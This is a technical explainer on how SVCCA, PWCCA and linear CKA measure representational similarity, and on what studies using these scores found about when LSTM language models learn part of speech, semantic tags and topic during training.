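# SVCCA and representational similarity tracking of LSTM language model training

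## LSTM language models and the question of when they learn linguistic structure

Representational similarity methods compare two neural networks, or one network at two stages of training, by the internal activity that the same input produces in each. One such method, SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis), gives a single score for the similarity of two layers. Between 2017 and 2021, a small group of researchers applied SVCCA and related scores to language models built from long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) to find out when in training these models begin to represent a word's grammatical category or a document's topic.

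A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. After "these cats live in that", a good English model gives "house" a fairly high probability and "of" almost none. Training gradually adjusts the model's weights over a large body of text so that the words that actually follow become more probable. Researchers usually measure the model's performance by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely candidates that would leave the same uncertainty about the next word, so lower is better. The training text has no labels for nouns and verbs, so whatever the model comes to represent about grammar is a by-product of predicting words.

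In 2017 LSTMs were the strongest language models. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2017) reported record perplexities of 57.3 on the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of English, and 65.8 on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. Transformers, which process the words of a passage in parallel, have since replaced LSTMs for most language modelling, partly because they train more efficiently, as *Structured Recurrent Mixers for Massively Parallelized Sequence Generation* (2026) notes. LSTMs still matter here because they were small enough for researchers to keep and compare a complete record of a training run, and because researchers first used SVCCA on them to follow the learning of linguistic categories.

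### How an LSTM reads a sentence

An LSTM takes in a text one word at a time. The embedding layer comes first. It is a lookup table with one vector for each word type, so "live" receives the same vector in "they live here" and in "live music". A recurrent layer then combines this vector, $x_t$ for the word at position $t$, with two vectors kept from the previous word: the hidden state $h_{t-1}$ and the cell state $c_{t-1}$. In the version that Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014), in *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, used for language modelling, with each part on its own line, the update is

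$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$ are the weights learned in training. The function $\sigma$ maps each entry to between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ maps each entry to between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The cell state $c_t$ is the memory. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of each old entry is kept, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate content $g_t$ is added. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory appears in the hidden state $h_t$, the vector passed to the rest of the network.

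For example, to choose the right verb form in the English sentence "the boy near the cars greets the guy", a model must keep track of the fact that "boy" is singular, even though the plural "cars" comes between it and the verb. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) examined a model with two recurrent layers of 650 units (entries of the hidden state) each. It found that the model carries number over such distances largely in two units of the upper layer, one for singular subjects and one for plural. At a singular subject, the singular unit's forget gate clears the old value and its input gate opens. Over the words in between, the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, so the value persists. The output gate opens just before the verb. Fixing the singular unit at zero reduced accuracy on sentences with a singular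 subject and an intervening plural noun from 87.2% to 54.2%, little better than guessing.

The model that Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, followed through training also has two recurrent layers. The hidden state of the first, $h^1_t$, serves as the input to the second, and an output layer turns the hidden state of the second, $h^2_t$, into a probability for each word in the vocabulary:

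$$p(\text{next word}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h^2_t + b)$$

With this wiring, the embedding layer can represent only the current word, while $h^1$ and $h^2$ can represent information from every word so far. Such models were tiny by present standards. Zaremba and colleagues trained one with 650 units per layer on the 929,000 training words of the Penn Treebank in about half a day on one GPU.

### Parts of speech, semantic tags and topics

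Saphra and Lopez looked for grammatical categories, for categories of meaning, and for the topic of the whole document. They illustrate the labels with a sentence from an article on pets:

| Labels | Classes | These | cats | live | in | that | house |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 17 | DET | NOUN | VERB | ADP | DET | NOUN |
| Part of speech, fine | 36 | DT | NNS | VBP | IN | DT | NN |
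| Semantic tag, coarse | 14 | DEM | ENT | EVE | ATT | DEM | ENT |
| Semantic tag, fine | 67 | PRX | CON | ENS | REL | DST | CON |
| Topic | 100 | pets | pets | pets | pets | pets | pets |

The coarse part-of-speech scheme tags "cats" simply as a noun. The fine one, which comes from the Penn Treebank, tags it as a plural noun (NNS) and "live" as a present-tense verb that is not third person singular (VBP). Semantic tags make distinctions that part-of-speech tags do not. "These" and "that" are both determiners, but the fine semantic scheme tags "these" as near (PRX, for proximal) and "that" as far (DST, for distal). It also tags commas differently depending on whether they join items, separate alternatives or set off an apposition. A word's topic label is the Wikipedia article it came from, so even "in" has the label "pets".

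Labels further down the table generally need more context. A part of speech usually follows from the word and a neighbour or two. For example, "live" could be a verb or an adjective, but "cats" just before it shows that it is a verb. Saphra and Lopez take semantic tags to depend on longer stretches of text, but the difference is small, and some semantic distinctions, like the one between "these" and "that", need no context at all. To identify a topic, a model has to accumulate vocabulary over a sentence or more, since a phrase like "in that house" doesn't show that an article is about pets. Part of speech and topic therefore give the clearest contrast between local and global structure among these labels. However, topic also has 100 classes, compared with 17 or 36 for part of speech, which makes it harder to predict regardless of how much context it needs.

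### Checkpoints, probes and taggers

Saphra and Lopez examined checkpoints, or saved copies, of their model from the end of each of 50 epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training text, which contained more than 227 million words, so even the first checkpoint comes after the model has processed all of that text once. "Early" in their results therefore refers to early epochs, and the checkpoints don't show how the model changed during the first one.

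To study a checkpoint, researchers hold its weights fixed, run it over a chosen text and record one layer's output at each word. These outputs form a representation matrix with one row per word and one column per unit. For example, a text of 10,000 words and a layer of 650 units give a 10,000 by 650 matrix.

The usual tool for finding out what such a matrix contains is a probe, which many papers call a diagnostic classifier. It is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as its input and learns from labelled examples to output a property such as part of speech. In the simplest case it is a single linear layer,

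$$\hat{y}_t = \mathrm{softmax}(W_p h_t + b_p),$$

where only $W_p$ and $b_p$ change while the probe trains. If it then labels new words accurately, researchers conclude that the layer encodes the property. Saphra (2021), in *Training Dynamics of Neural Language Models*, reviews the objections to this inference, one of which is that probes often detect properties the model does not need for its task.

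A tagger is a separate network trained from scratch to label words. It has its own embedding and recurrent layers and never receives the language model's hidden states. An input tagger labels the word it has just read. A next-tag predictor labels the next word, so its task is closer to the language model's. After "these cats live in that", the next-tag predictor's target is NOUN, while the language model's target is "house". When the tags are topics, the input tagger and the next-tag predictor have nearly the same task, since the next word almost always comes from the same article.

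### Why units do not line up

Comparing two representation matrices for the same text column by column, unit 1 with unit 1 and unit 2 with unit 2, fails because no function is tied to a particular unit. Lakretz and colleagues found their plural unit at position 776. They reproduced their main findings in models that started from different random weights, but nothing in the architecture would make a plural unit appear at 776 again.

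*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) compared four image-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but when the researchers paired each unit in one network's first layer with the most similar unit in another's, the correlations ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1. Groups of units in different networks covered the same low-dimensional spaces, but along different axes. One network might use six units to cover a space that another covers with five.

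Reordering is the simplest way for two layers to differ on paper while doing the same work. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, set out the general case. Suppose a layer's activations $X$ feed the next layer through weights $W$. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$XW = (XA)(A^{-1}W),$$

so a network with activations $XA$ and correspondingly altered weights passes on exactly the same signal. The matrix $A$ can permute the units, rescale them, or rotate them so that each new unit is a mixture of old ones. Take two uncorrelated units $a$ and $b$ with equal variance, and a second network that holds $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$ instead. The two pairs contain the same information, but no unit in one correlates with a unit in the other at more than 0.71 in absolute value. If a network spreads a single feature evenly over 650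 such units, the correlation with each falls to about 0.04.

Reordering the units of an LSTM layer, or flipping the sign of one, is an exact symmetry because the model makes the same predictions once the connecting weights are changed to match. Rotation is a looser equivalence. A later layer can undo it, but each LSTM unit has its own gates and its own $\tanh$, so the layer could not in general produce the rotated states itself. There is evidence from image networks that the axes matter in practice. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports that accuracy dropped significantly when a layer of a trained network was randomly rotated and frozen, even after the remaining layers were retrained. A score that ignores rotation therefore discards some information about how a network works. A unit-by-unit score is worse, though, because it can rate two layers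 as nearly unrelated when they carry the same information.

The problem is milder for two checkpoints of a single run, because they share their starting weights and each unit keeps some of its identity. But training can still move a property from many units into a few. Saphra found that word representations in LSTMs concentrate on a small number of units late in training. Comparing the checkpoints unit by unit could not distinguish this reorganisation from learning something new. SVCCA and related methods avoid this difficulty by comparing combinations of units.

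### What was unknown in 2018

By 2018 there was good evidence that trained LSTMs capture some syntax. Lakretz and colleagues describe a series of agreement tests in which LSTM language models had mixed results in 2016 but reached near human performance by 2018. Researchers disputed how much of that success came from real syntactic generalisation, because a crude rule, such as giving the verb the same number as the first noun in the sentence, can account for part of it.

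Researchers had also found roughly which layers encode different linguistic properties. Saphra and Lopez cite Blevins and colleagues, who found a word's part of speech in lower layers and that of its syntactic parent in higher ones, and Belinkov and colleagues, who found part of speech in lower layers and semantic category in higher layers of translation models. Raghu and colleagues, who introduced SVCCA in 2017, had reported that lower layers reach their final form sooner than higher layers. Together, these results suggested that a model learns local categories first. Saphra and Lopez called this likely, but it inferred when a model learns a property from where the property is encoded, using results from different networks. That inference is uncertain because a layer can encode part of speech long before it stops changing, and a model can learn two properties in the same layer at different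 times.

Almost all of this work examined finished models. Saphra objects that a pattern in a finished model may be left over from a strategy the model used early in training, or may be a side effect of the input with no bearing on its predictions, and that researchers cannot distinguish these cases from a single checkpoint. The studies that followed training focused on images. Saphra writes that Raghu and colleagues and their successors looked at LSTMs "only tangentially", with Raghu and colleagues including one plot in an appendix, and that neither group asked about linguistic categories.

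Later studies rely on three comparisons, which are easy to confuse because each produces a curve over checkpoints. In one, researchers compare each layer at every checkpoint with the same layer at the end of training. The curves show how fast the layers settle and in what order. They don't show what a layer has learned about language, so a layer that is 90% of the way to its final state by this measure might have learned grammar, topic or neither.

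Comparing the language model with a tagger relates the similarity score to linguistic structure. The tagger is fully trained and then held fixed, while the language model's checkpoints change. Both networks read the same text, and a rising score means that the language model's layer is representing the words more like the tagger does. Because the shared input alone produces some similarity, Saphra and Lopez obtained a baseline from taggers trained on randomly shuffled labels.

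The remaining comparison is between the similarity score and a probe's accuracy at the same checkpoints. The two curves can disagree without either being wrong. Probe accuracy depends on whether a classifier can extract the tag from the hidden state, which may take only a small part of the layer's activity, while the similarity score depends on how much of the two layers' activity matches. A layer could encode part of speech in a few directions and use the rest for other information, and it would then have high probe accuracy but low similarity to a tagger.

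## How SVCCA, PWCCA and CKA turn two layers into one number

SVCCA, PWCCA (projection weighted CCA) and linear CKA (linear centered kernel alignment) all compare two representation matrices, $A$ and $B$, for the same $n$ words in the same order. The two layers can differ in width, so $A$ has $d_A$ columns and $B$ has $d_B$. Each score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the layers share directions, meaning linear combinations of their units. The scores differ mainly in how much weight they give each direction.

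A small example brings out the differences. Let $p$, $q$, $e$ and $f$ be four quantities that vary from word to word, each with a variance of 1 and none correlated with any other. Two layers of three units each contain

$$A = (3p,\; q,\; 0.1e), \qquad B = (p+q,\; p-q,\; 0.1f).$$

Here $p$ and $q$ stand for features of the text, and $e$ and $f$ for noise. Both layers contain $p$ and $q$ in full, although $B$ mixes them across two units. The variance of $p$ is nine times that of $q$ in $A$ but equal to it in $B$. Each layer's third unit holds a faint signal that the other layer lacks.

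### Canonical correlations

SVCCA and PWCCA build on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method that Harold Hotelling published in 1936. After subtracting each column's mean, CCA finds the weights $w$ for the units of $A$ and $s$ for the units of $B$ that make the two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible:

$$\rho = \max_{w,\,s}\; \frac{w^\top \Sigma_{AB}\, s}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma_{AA}\, w}\;\sqrt{s^\top \Sigma_{BB}\, s}}$$

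The matrices $\Sigma_{AA}$ and $\Sigma_{BB}$ hold the covariances between units within each layer, and $\Sigma_{AB}$ holds those between the units of one layer and the units of the other. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, give the standard solution. Substituting $w = \Sigma_{AA}^{-1/2}u$ and $s = \Sigma_{BB}^{-1/2}v$ reduces the denominator to the lengths of $u$ and $v$, and a singular value decomposition (SVD) then solves the problem:

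$$\Sigma_{AA}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{AB}\,\Sigma_{BB}^{-1/2} = U \Lambda V^\top$$

An SVD splits a matrix into two sets of perpendicular directions, $U$ and $V$, and a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ of non-negative singular values in decreasing order. Here the singular values are the canonical correlations $\rho_1 \ge \rho_2 \ge \dots$, and there are as many of them as there are units in the narrower layer. Each pair of directions has the highest correlation possible among directions uncorrelated with all the earlier ones.

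In the example, half the sum of $B$'s first two units is $p$, and half their difference is $q$. Each matches a unit of $A$ exactly, which gives two canonical correlations of 1. The remaining units, $e$ and $f$, have a correlation of 0, so the mean canonical correlation is $(1+1+0)/3 = 0.67$.

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ rescales every direction in a layer to the same variance, so $e$ counts as much as $p$ in this average, even though $p$ has 900 times the variance of $e$ in $A$.

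### The truncation step in SVCCA

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, added a step that removes faint directions before CCA. It applies an SVD to each centred layer separately:

$$A = U_A S_A V_A^\top$$

The columns of $U_A$ are perpendicular patterns of activity over the $n$ words, and the diagonal entries $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$ of $S_A$ give their sizes. The variance along direction $i$ is proportional to $s_i^2$. SVCCA retains the smallest number of directions, $k_A$, that accounts for 99% of the layer's variance,

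$$\frac{\sum_{i \le k_A} s_i^2}{\sum_{i} s_i^2} \ge 0.99,$$

and does the same for $B$. It then computes the canonical correlations between the two reduced layers and averages them:

$$\mathrm{SVCCA}(A,B) = \frac{1}{\min(k_A, k_B)} \sum_i \rho_i$$

The first two units of $A$ account for 99.9% of its variance (10 of 10.01), and the first two units of $B$ account for 99.8% (4 of 4.01). SVCCA therefore drops $e$ and $f$, leaving two correlations of 1 and a score of 1.0.

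Raghu and colleagues truncate mainly because many low-variance directions in neural networks are mostly noise. In an image classifier with a layer of 512 units, they found that 25 well-chosen directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer. But they chose those directions by comparing two networks with SVCCA, not by variance, so the result shows that a few directions can be enough, but not that the low-variance ones are useless. Another reason to truncate is numerical. Kornblith and colleagues note that small disturbances can change the output of CCA a great deal when some directions in a layer have far less variance than others.

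Raghu and colleagues illustrate the need for truncation with three imaginary layers. The small layer has 50 dimensions. The noisy layer has 200, of which 50 match the small layer perfectly and 150 are noise. The rich layer also has 200, with the same 50 matching dimensions and 150 that carry other useful information. CCA gives 50 correlations of 1 whether it compares the small layer with the noisy one or the rich one. The SVD distinguishes the two cases because about 50 directions are enough to describe the noisy layer, while the rich layer needs many more.

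But the SVCCA score in their example is 1 in both cases, because it averages over the smaller layer. Only the number of retained directions differs. Truncation changes the score when both layers are wide. Suppose two noisy layers share 50 directions and each has 150 noise directions of its own. The mean canonical correlation is 50/200, or 0.25, while SVCCA is 1. For two rich layers that share only 50 directions, both scores are close to 0.25, as they should be.

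For SVCCA to drop all 150 noise directions, they must also hold no more than 1% of the variance in total. If each shared direction has a standard deviation of 1, each noise direction's must be below about 0.06.

### Projection weights

Under truncation a direction counts either fully or not at all. PWCCA instead includes every direction and gives it a weight. Morcos and colleagues proposed it after finding, in LSTM language models among other networks, that many canonical correlations with the final state were still changing after the model's performance had levelled off. They took the directions involved to be noise. Let $a_j$ be column $j$ of $A$, and let $h_i$ be the values of $A$'s $i$-th canonical direction over all the words, scaled to length 1. The weights and the score are

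$$\tilde\alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, a_j\rangle|, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\tilde\alpha_i}{\sum_k \tilde\alpha_k}, \qquad \mathrm{PWCCA}(A,B) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \rho_i.$$

A direction gets a large weight if it accounts for much of the activity of many units. In the example, the weights of $p$, $q$ and $e$ are in the ratio 3 : 1 : 0.1, so the score is $(3+1)/4.1$, or about 0.98. The third decimal place depends on the software, because $p$ and $q$ both have a correlation of 1 and a program may return any two perpendicular mixtures of them. The score can fall anywhere between 0.976 and 0.983.

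The weights come from $A$ alone, so $\mathrm{PWCCA}(A,B)$ and $\mathrm{PWCCA}(B,A)$ generally differ. For the layers $(3p, e)$ and $(p, 3f)$, the score is 0.75 with weights from the first layer and 0.25 with weights from the second. When a training curve compares checkpoints with the final model, the score measures how much of the final layer's main activity a checkpoint already has if the weights come from the final model, and how much of the checkpoint's main activity remains in the final model if they come from the checkpoint.

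Morcos and colleagues tested the weighting on artificial layers of 200 units and 2,000 data points. In each test, between 20 and 199 units held a signal that both layers shared, up to a rotation. The rest held independent noise, with a scale parameter of 0.1, compared with 1 for the signal. As the proportion of signal fell, the mean canonical correlation increasingly understated the shared structure. SVCCA understated it less, and PWCCA was largely unaffected.

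The 99% rule explains why SVCCA lagged behind. With 20 signal units and 180 noise units, the noise holds at least 8% of the total variance even if its standard deviation is 0.1, so SVCCA must keep most of the noise directions to reach 99%. With 100 or more signal units, the noise holds about 1% or less, and truncation removes nearly all of it.

The simulation assumes that signal is strong and noise is weak. Morcos and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that networks usually still work after their smallest weights are removed. But a weak direction can still matter. If the two number units that Lakretz and colleagues found had average variance, they would account for only 0.3% of the variance in their 650-unit layer, so a complete mismatch in those two units would barely change any of these scores.

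The absolute values in the weights make PWCCA harder to interpret. Kornblith and colleagues show that if $A$ is no wider than $B$, squaring both $|\langle h_i, a_j\rangle|$ and $\rho_i$ gives the share of $A$'s variance that a linear regression on $B$ explains. In the example, that share is 10/10.01, or 0.999.

### Linear CKA

Linear CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing networks in 2019, skips the search for matching directions. For centred matrices it is

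$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\lVert B^\top A\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A^\top A\rVert_F \,\lVert B^\top B\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Up to a constant that cancels, the numerator adds up the squared covariances between every unit of $A$ and every unit of $B$. In the example, $3p$ has a covariance of 3 with both $p+q$ and $p-q$, while $q$ has covariances of 1 and −1, and the third units contribute nothing. The result is

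$$\frac{3^2 + 3^2 + 1^2 + (-1)^2}{\sqrt{9^2+1^2+0.01^2}\;\sqrt{2^2+2^2+0.01^2}} = \frac{20}{25.6} = 0.78.$$

The numerator also equals $\mathrm{tr}(AA^\top BB^\top)$, which gives CKA a second interpretation. The matrix $AA^\top$ contains the inner product of the hidden states for every pair of words, so it records which words the layer represents as similar. CKA is high when the two layers represent the same pairs of words as similar. Statisticians have used the same quantity since the 1970s under the name RV coefficient (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*).

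Its relation to CCA becomes clear when both are in terms of the SVD. Let $u^A_i$ be the $i$-th column of $U_A$, and let $\lambda^A_i = s_i^2$ measure the variance along it, with the same notation for $B$. Kornblith and colleagues show that

$$\frac{1}{\min(d_A,d_B)}\sum_i \rho_i^2 = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \langle u^A_i, u^B_j\rangle^2}{\min(d_A,d_B)}, \qquad \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda^A_i \lambda^B_j \langle u^A_i, u^B_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda^A_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda^B_j)^2}}.$$

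Both formulas add up the same squared overlaps. The mean squared canonical correlation counts them equally, while CKA multiplies each one by the variances of both directions. Unlike PWCCA's weighting, this one treats the two layers symmetrically. It also makes CKA sensitive to how each layer's variance is divided among its directions, which is why the example scores 0.78 even though noise has almost no effect on the score. If $A$ contained $p$ instead of $3p$, $p$ and $q$ would have equal variance in both layers, and CKA would rise to 1.00.

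### What each score ignores

The table shows how the scores respond to changes in one of the two layers.

| Change to one layer | Mean CCA | SVCCA | PWCCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant to a unit | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
| Multiplying the whole layer by a constant | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
| Reordering the units | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
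| Rotating the layer | Ignores | Ignores | Responds, if the layer supplies the weights | Ignores |
| Rescaling units separately, or any other invertible linear map | Ignores | Ignores only if it retains the same directions | Responds, if the layer supplies the weights | Responds |

Reordering the units does not change PWCCA's weights, because they are sums over all the units, although Klabunde and colleagues list PWCCA as sensitive to reordering. Rotation can change the weights, because the sum of absolute values grows when a direction spreads over more units. A direction that appears in one unit as $3p$ contributes 3 to its weight, but if two units each contain $3p/\sqrt2$, it contributes about 4.2.

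Raghu and colleagues describe SVCCA as unaffected by any affine transformation, meaning an invertible linear map plus a shift. This is true of the CCA step but not of the whole method, because rescaling a unit can change which directions are kept after truncation. The next table shows the effect of changing one unit of $A$ at a time while $B$ stays the same. The ranges for PWCCA come from the tie between $p$ and $q$.

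| Score | Original example | $3p$ becomes $p$ | $0.1e$ becomes $10e$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| SVCCA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| PWCCA, weights from $A$ | 0.98 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.29–0.36 |
| Linear CKA | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

When the third unit becomes $10e$, it and $3p$ account for 99.1% of the variance, so SVCCA keeps $e$ and drops $q$. This leaves one correlation of 1 and one of 0.

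Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity score should not ignore every invertible linear map, even though the next layer can undo any of them, because such maps can change how a network trains. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights, learns fastest along the directions with the most variance, at least in the simple cases that theorists have worked out. Kornblith and colleagues also found that image networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar high-variance directions, so variance carries information that CCA discards. CCA gives the same score whether two networks match only in their highest-variance directions or only in their lowest-variance ones.

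The choice of measure affects what counts as change during training. Suppose an LSTM layer represents both part of speech and topic from an early checkpoint, and the only later change is that it amplifies topic. Mean CCA would show no change, but linear CKA would show one. SVCCA would show a change only if the amplification moved a direction across the 99% variance threshold.

### Different calculations under the same name

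The 99% rule has two versions. Raghu and colleagues describe it in terms of variance in the main text of their paper, as do Saphra and Lopez in their LSTM study. Raghu and colleagues' appendix instead uses the sum of the singular values, without squaring them, and keeps enough directions to reach 99% of that sum. Squaring gives large values more weight, so the appendix version never keeps fewer directions than the variance version and often keeps more.

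In the example, SVCCA's truncation step has an effect only if the 99% threshold applies to variance rather than to the sum of the singular values. $A$'s singular values are in the ratio 3 : 1 : 0.1, so the first two make up 99.9% of the variance but only 97.6% of the sum. For $B$, the first two make up 96.6% of the sum. If the threshold applies to the sum, both layers keep all three directions, and SVCCA falls from 1.0 to 0.67, the same as mean CCA.

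The averaging step varies too. Raghu and colleagues' formula divides by "the size of the smaller of the two layers", which, read literally, means the number of units before truncation. That would also give 0.67. Later descriptions average over the directions that remain after truncation. Saphra and Lopez compute only the top canonical directions and treat their number as an adjustable setting, without giving its value. A lower setting raises the average because it leaves out the weakest correlations. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) keeps the top ten components of each layer, regardless of how much variance they account for, and averages squared correlations.

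The other scores have the same problem. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) defines each PWCCA weight as the sum of a canonical variable's absolute values over the examples, without using the original units. If the canonical variables have equal variance, as they usually do, and roughly normal distributions, these weights are almost equal. The score for the example would then be about 0.67 instead of 0.98. For CKA, *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) reports that variants in published code gave different scores for the same pair of datasets.

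A curve from one implementation can still show when a layer changes most, because the score is computed the same way at every checkpoint. Comparing absolute scores between papers is much less reliable. Even within one paper, an average hides how the correlations are distributed. An SVCCA score of 0.5 could mean that half of the directions match perfectly and the rest not at all, or that every direction matches moderately well.

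### The score of two unrelated layers

Unrelated layers score above 0, because with many units to combine, some combinations will correlate by accident. The size of this effect follows from a short geometric argument. After centring, each unit's activity over $n$ words is a vector whose entries add up to zero, so it lies in a space of $n-1$ dimensions. Layer $B$ covers $d_B$ of these dimensions. A vector of length 1 that has nothing to do with $B$ will on average have a share $d_B/(n-1)$ of its squared length within them. Layer $A$ supplies $d_A$ perpendicular vectors of this kind, and their shares add up to the sum of the squared canonical correlations:

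$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \rho_i^2\Big] = \frac{d_A d_B}{n-1}$$

Dividing by the number of correlations, which is the smaller width, leaves a mean squared canonical correlation of

$$\frac{\max(d_A, d_B)}{n-1}.$$

Gröger and colleagues prove that when two layers are independent and each layer's units are uncorrelated with variance 1, the squared covariances between the layers add up to $d_A d_B/(n-1)$ on average.

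Saphra and Lopez computed their scores on a test corpus of 191,000 words. For layers of 200 units, a width chosen here for illustration, the mean squared correlation would be 200/190,999, or about 0.001, which corresponds to a typical correlation of 0.03. With 650 units, the typical correlation would be 0.06. For SVCCA, the number of retained directions replaces the layer width in this calculation, so truncation lowers these values.

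Small samples make this much worse. In Morcos and colleagues' simulation, with 200 units and 2,000 data points, unrelated directions typically correlate at about 0.3. With $n$ data points, the formula gives 1 once the wider layer has $n-1$ independent directions. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that any score unchanged by all invertible linear maps gives the same result for every layer whose activations have rank $n$, however different those layers are.

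Linear CKA has its own chance level. The same geometric argument gives approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt{r_A r_B}}{n-1}, \qquad r = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio $r$ is the effective number of directions that share a layer's variance. It equals the layer's width if all directions have the same variance and is close to 1 if a single direction dominates. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that CKA's chance level therefore grows with the effective dimension of each layer, while a debiased version has a chance level of zero. If an LSTM's effective dimension changes during training, so does the chance level of ordinary CKA, although with 200 units and 191,000 words it cannot exceed about 0.001.

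These figures treat every word as an independent observation. But an LSTM carries much of its hidden state from one word to the next, so 191,000 consecutive words provide less evidence than 191,000 independent ones. If they were equivalent to only 19,100 independent words, the typical chance correlation for 200 units would rise from 0.03 to 0.10. The problem is greatest for activity that reflects topic. Saphra and Lopez's test corpus came from 100 articles, so activity that varies only between articles takes at most 100 different values. Unrelated layers with many such directions could match closely by chance.

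Researchers can also estimate the chance level directly. Gröger and colleagues shuffle the rows of one matrix so that they no longer correspond to the same words, recompute the score, and repeat this 200 times in their simulations. They take roughly the 95th percentile of the resulting scores as a threshold $\tau$ and convert the original score $s$ to

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right).$$

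A perfect match still scores 1, and anything at or below the threshold scores 0. But shuffling single words destroys the dependence between neighbours, which sets the threshold too low for running text. Gröger and colleagues warn that grouped samples need restricted shuffles that preserve their dependence. For an LSTM, that could mean shuffling long blocks of text whole.

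## Comparing each layer with its own final state: which layers settle first

The simplest use of these scores, comparing a layer with its own final state, needs no second network. For layer $\ell$ at step $t$ of a run that ends at step $T$, the similarity to the final state is

$$s_\ell(t) = \mathrm{score}\big(A_\ell^{(t)},\, A_\ell^{(T)}\big),$$

where the score can be SVCCA, PWCCA or linear CKA. A layer settles early if its curve comes close to 1 early.

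In two networks that Raghu and colleagues trained to classify small photographs, the layers settled in order from the input upward, except for the very top layers. They used this pattern, called bottom-up convergence, to save computation by freezing the layers one by one from the bottom up at evenly spaced points in training. Accuracy on new images did not fall and seemed to improve.

### Three studies of LSTMs

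Three groups made the same measurement on LSTM language models, and one of them found the opposite order.

| Study | Training text | Recurrent layers | Score | Settled first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues | Penn Treebank | Five, according to Saphra and Lopez | SVCCA | Lower layers |
| Morcos and colleagues | Penn Treebank | Shallow model | PWCCA | Lower layers |
| Morcos and colleagues | WikiText-2 | Shallow and deeper models | PWCCA | Lower layers |
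| Saphra and Lopez | 227 million words of Wikipedia | Two | SVCCA | Upper layer, slightly |

Raghu and colleagues' evidence is a single plot in an appendix. Morcos and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they used two corpora and repeated the comparison with cosine and Euclidean distance. These distances compare the two checkpoints unit by unit, without searching for matching directions as CCA does. The curves were noisier, but the layers settled in the same order, so CCA's search does not explain the bottom-up convergence in these models.

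The results for the deeper WikiText-2 model are less clear. Morcos and colleagues found that these results changed noticeably when they replaced PWCCA with the plain average of the canonical correlations, and they take this as a reason to prefer the weighted score. It also means the order in which layers settle can depend on how much weight the score gives to minor directions.

In Saphra and Lopez's model, $h^1$ settled slightly after $h^2$. The gap is small and comes from one training run, so a different random start might remove it. But their curves show no sign of the clear lead for the lower layer that the other studies suggest.

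### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Saphra and Lopez suggest that the difference comes from their much larger training set, which gave the model enough data in the early epochs. The effect could be large, because their first checkpoint, at the end of the first epoch, came after about 162,000 weight updates, one for each batch of 1,400 words (40 sequences of 35 words). With batches of that size, an epoch of the 929,000-word Penn Treebank would give only about 660 updates, so a model would need about 244 epochs to reach the same number.

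A curve with one point per epoch thus covers very different stages of learning on the two corpora. On the Penn Treebank, it includes the first few thousand updates. On Saphra and Lopez's corpus, it starts long after them, so $h^1$ could have been closer to its final state than the higher layers were early on, but no longer by the first checkpoint. The data-size explanation therefore depends largely on the spacing of checkpoints. Saving the same model every few hundred updates during its first epoch would test this explanation.

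The choice of checkpoints can distort conclusions about when features develop. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracked features in the output weights of Pythia-1B, a transformer language model, by fitting one dictionary of features to many checkpoints together. In the original dictionary, 24.1% of the features peaked early and then decayed. After refitting without the checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02% did. Removing those checkpoints from the original curves without refitting still left 25.4%, so the early checkpoints had affected which features the method found. Similarity to the final state avoids this problem because each checkpoint's score is computed separately, so missing checkpoints leave gaps in the curve but don't change the other scores.

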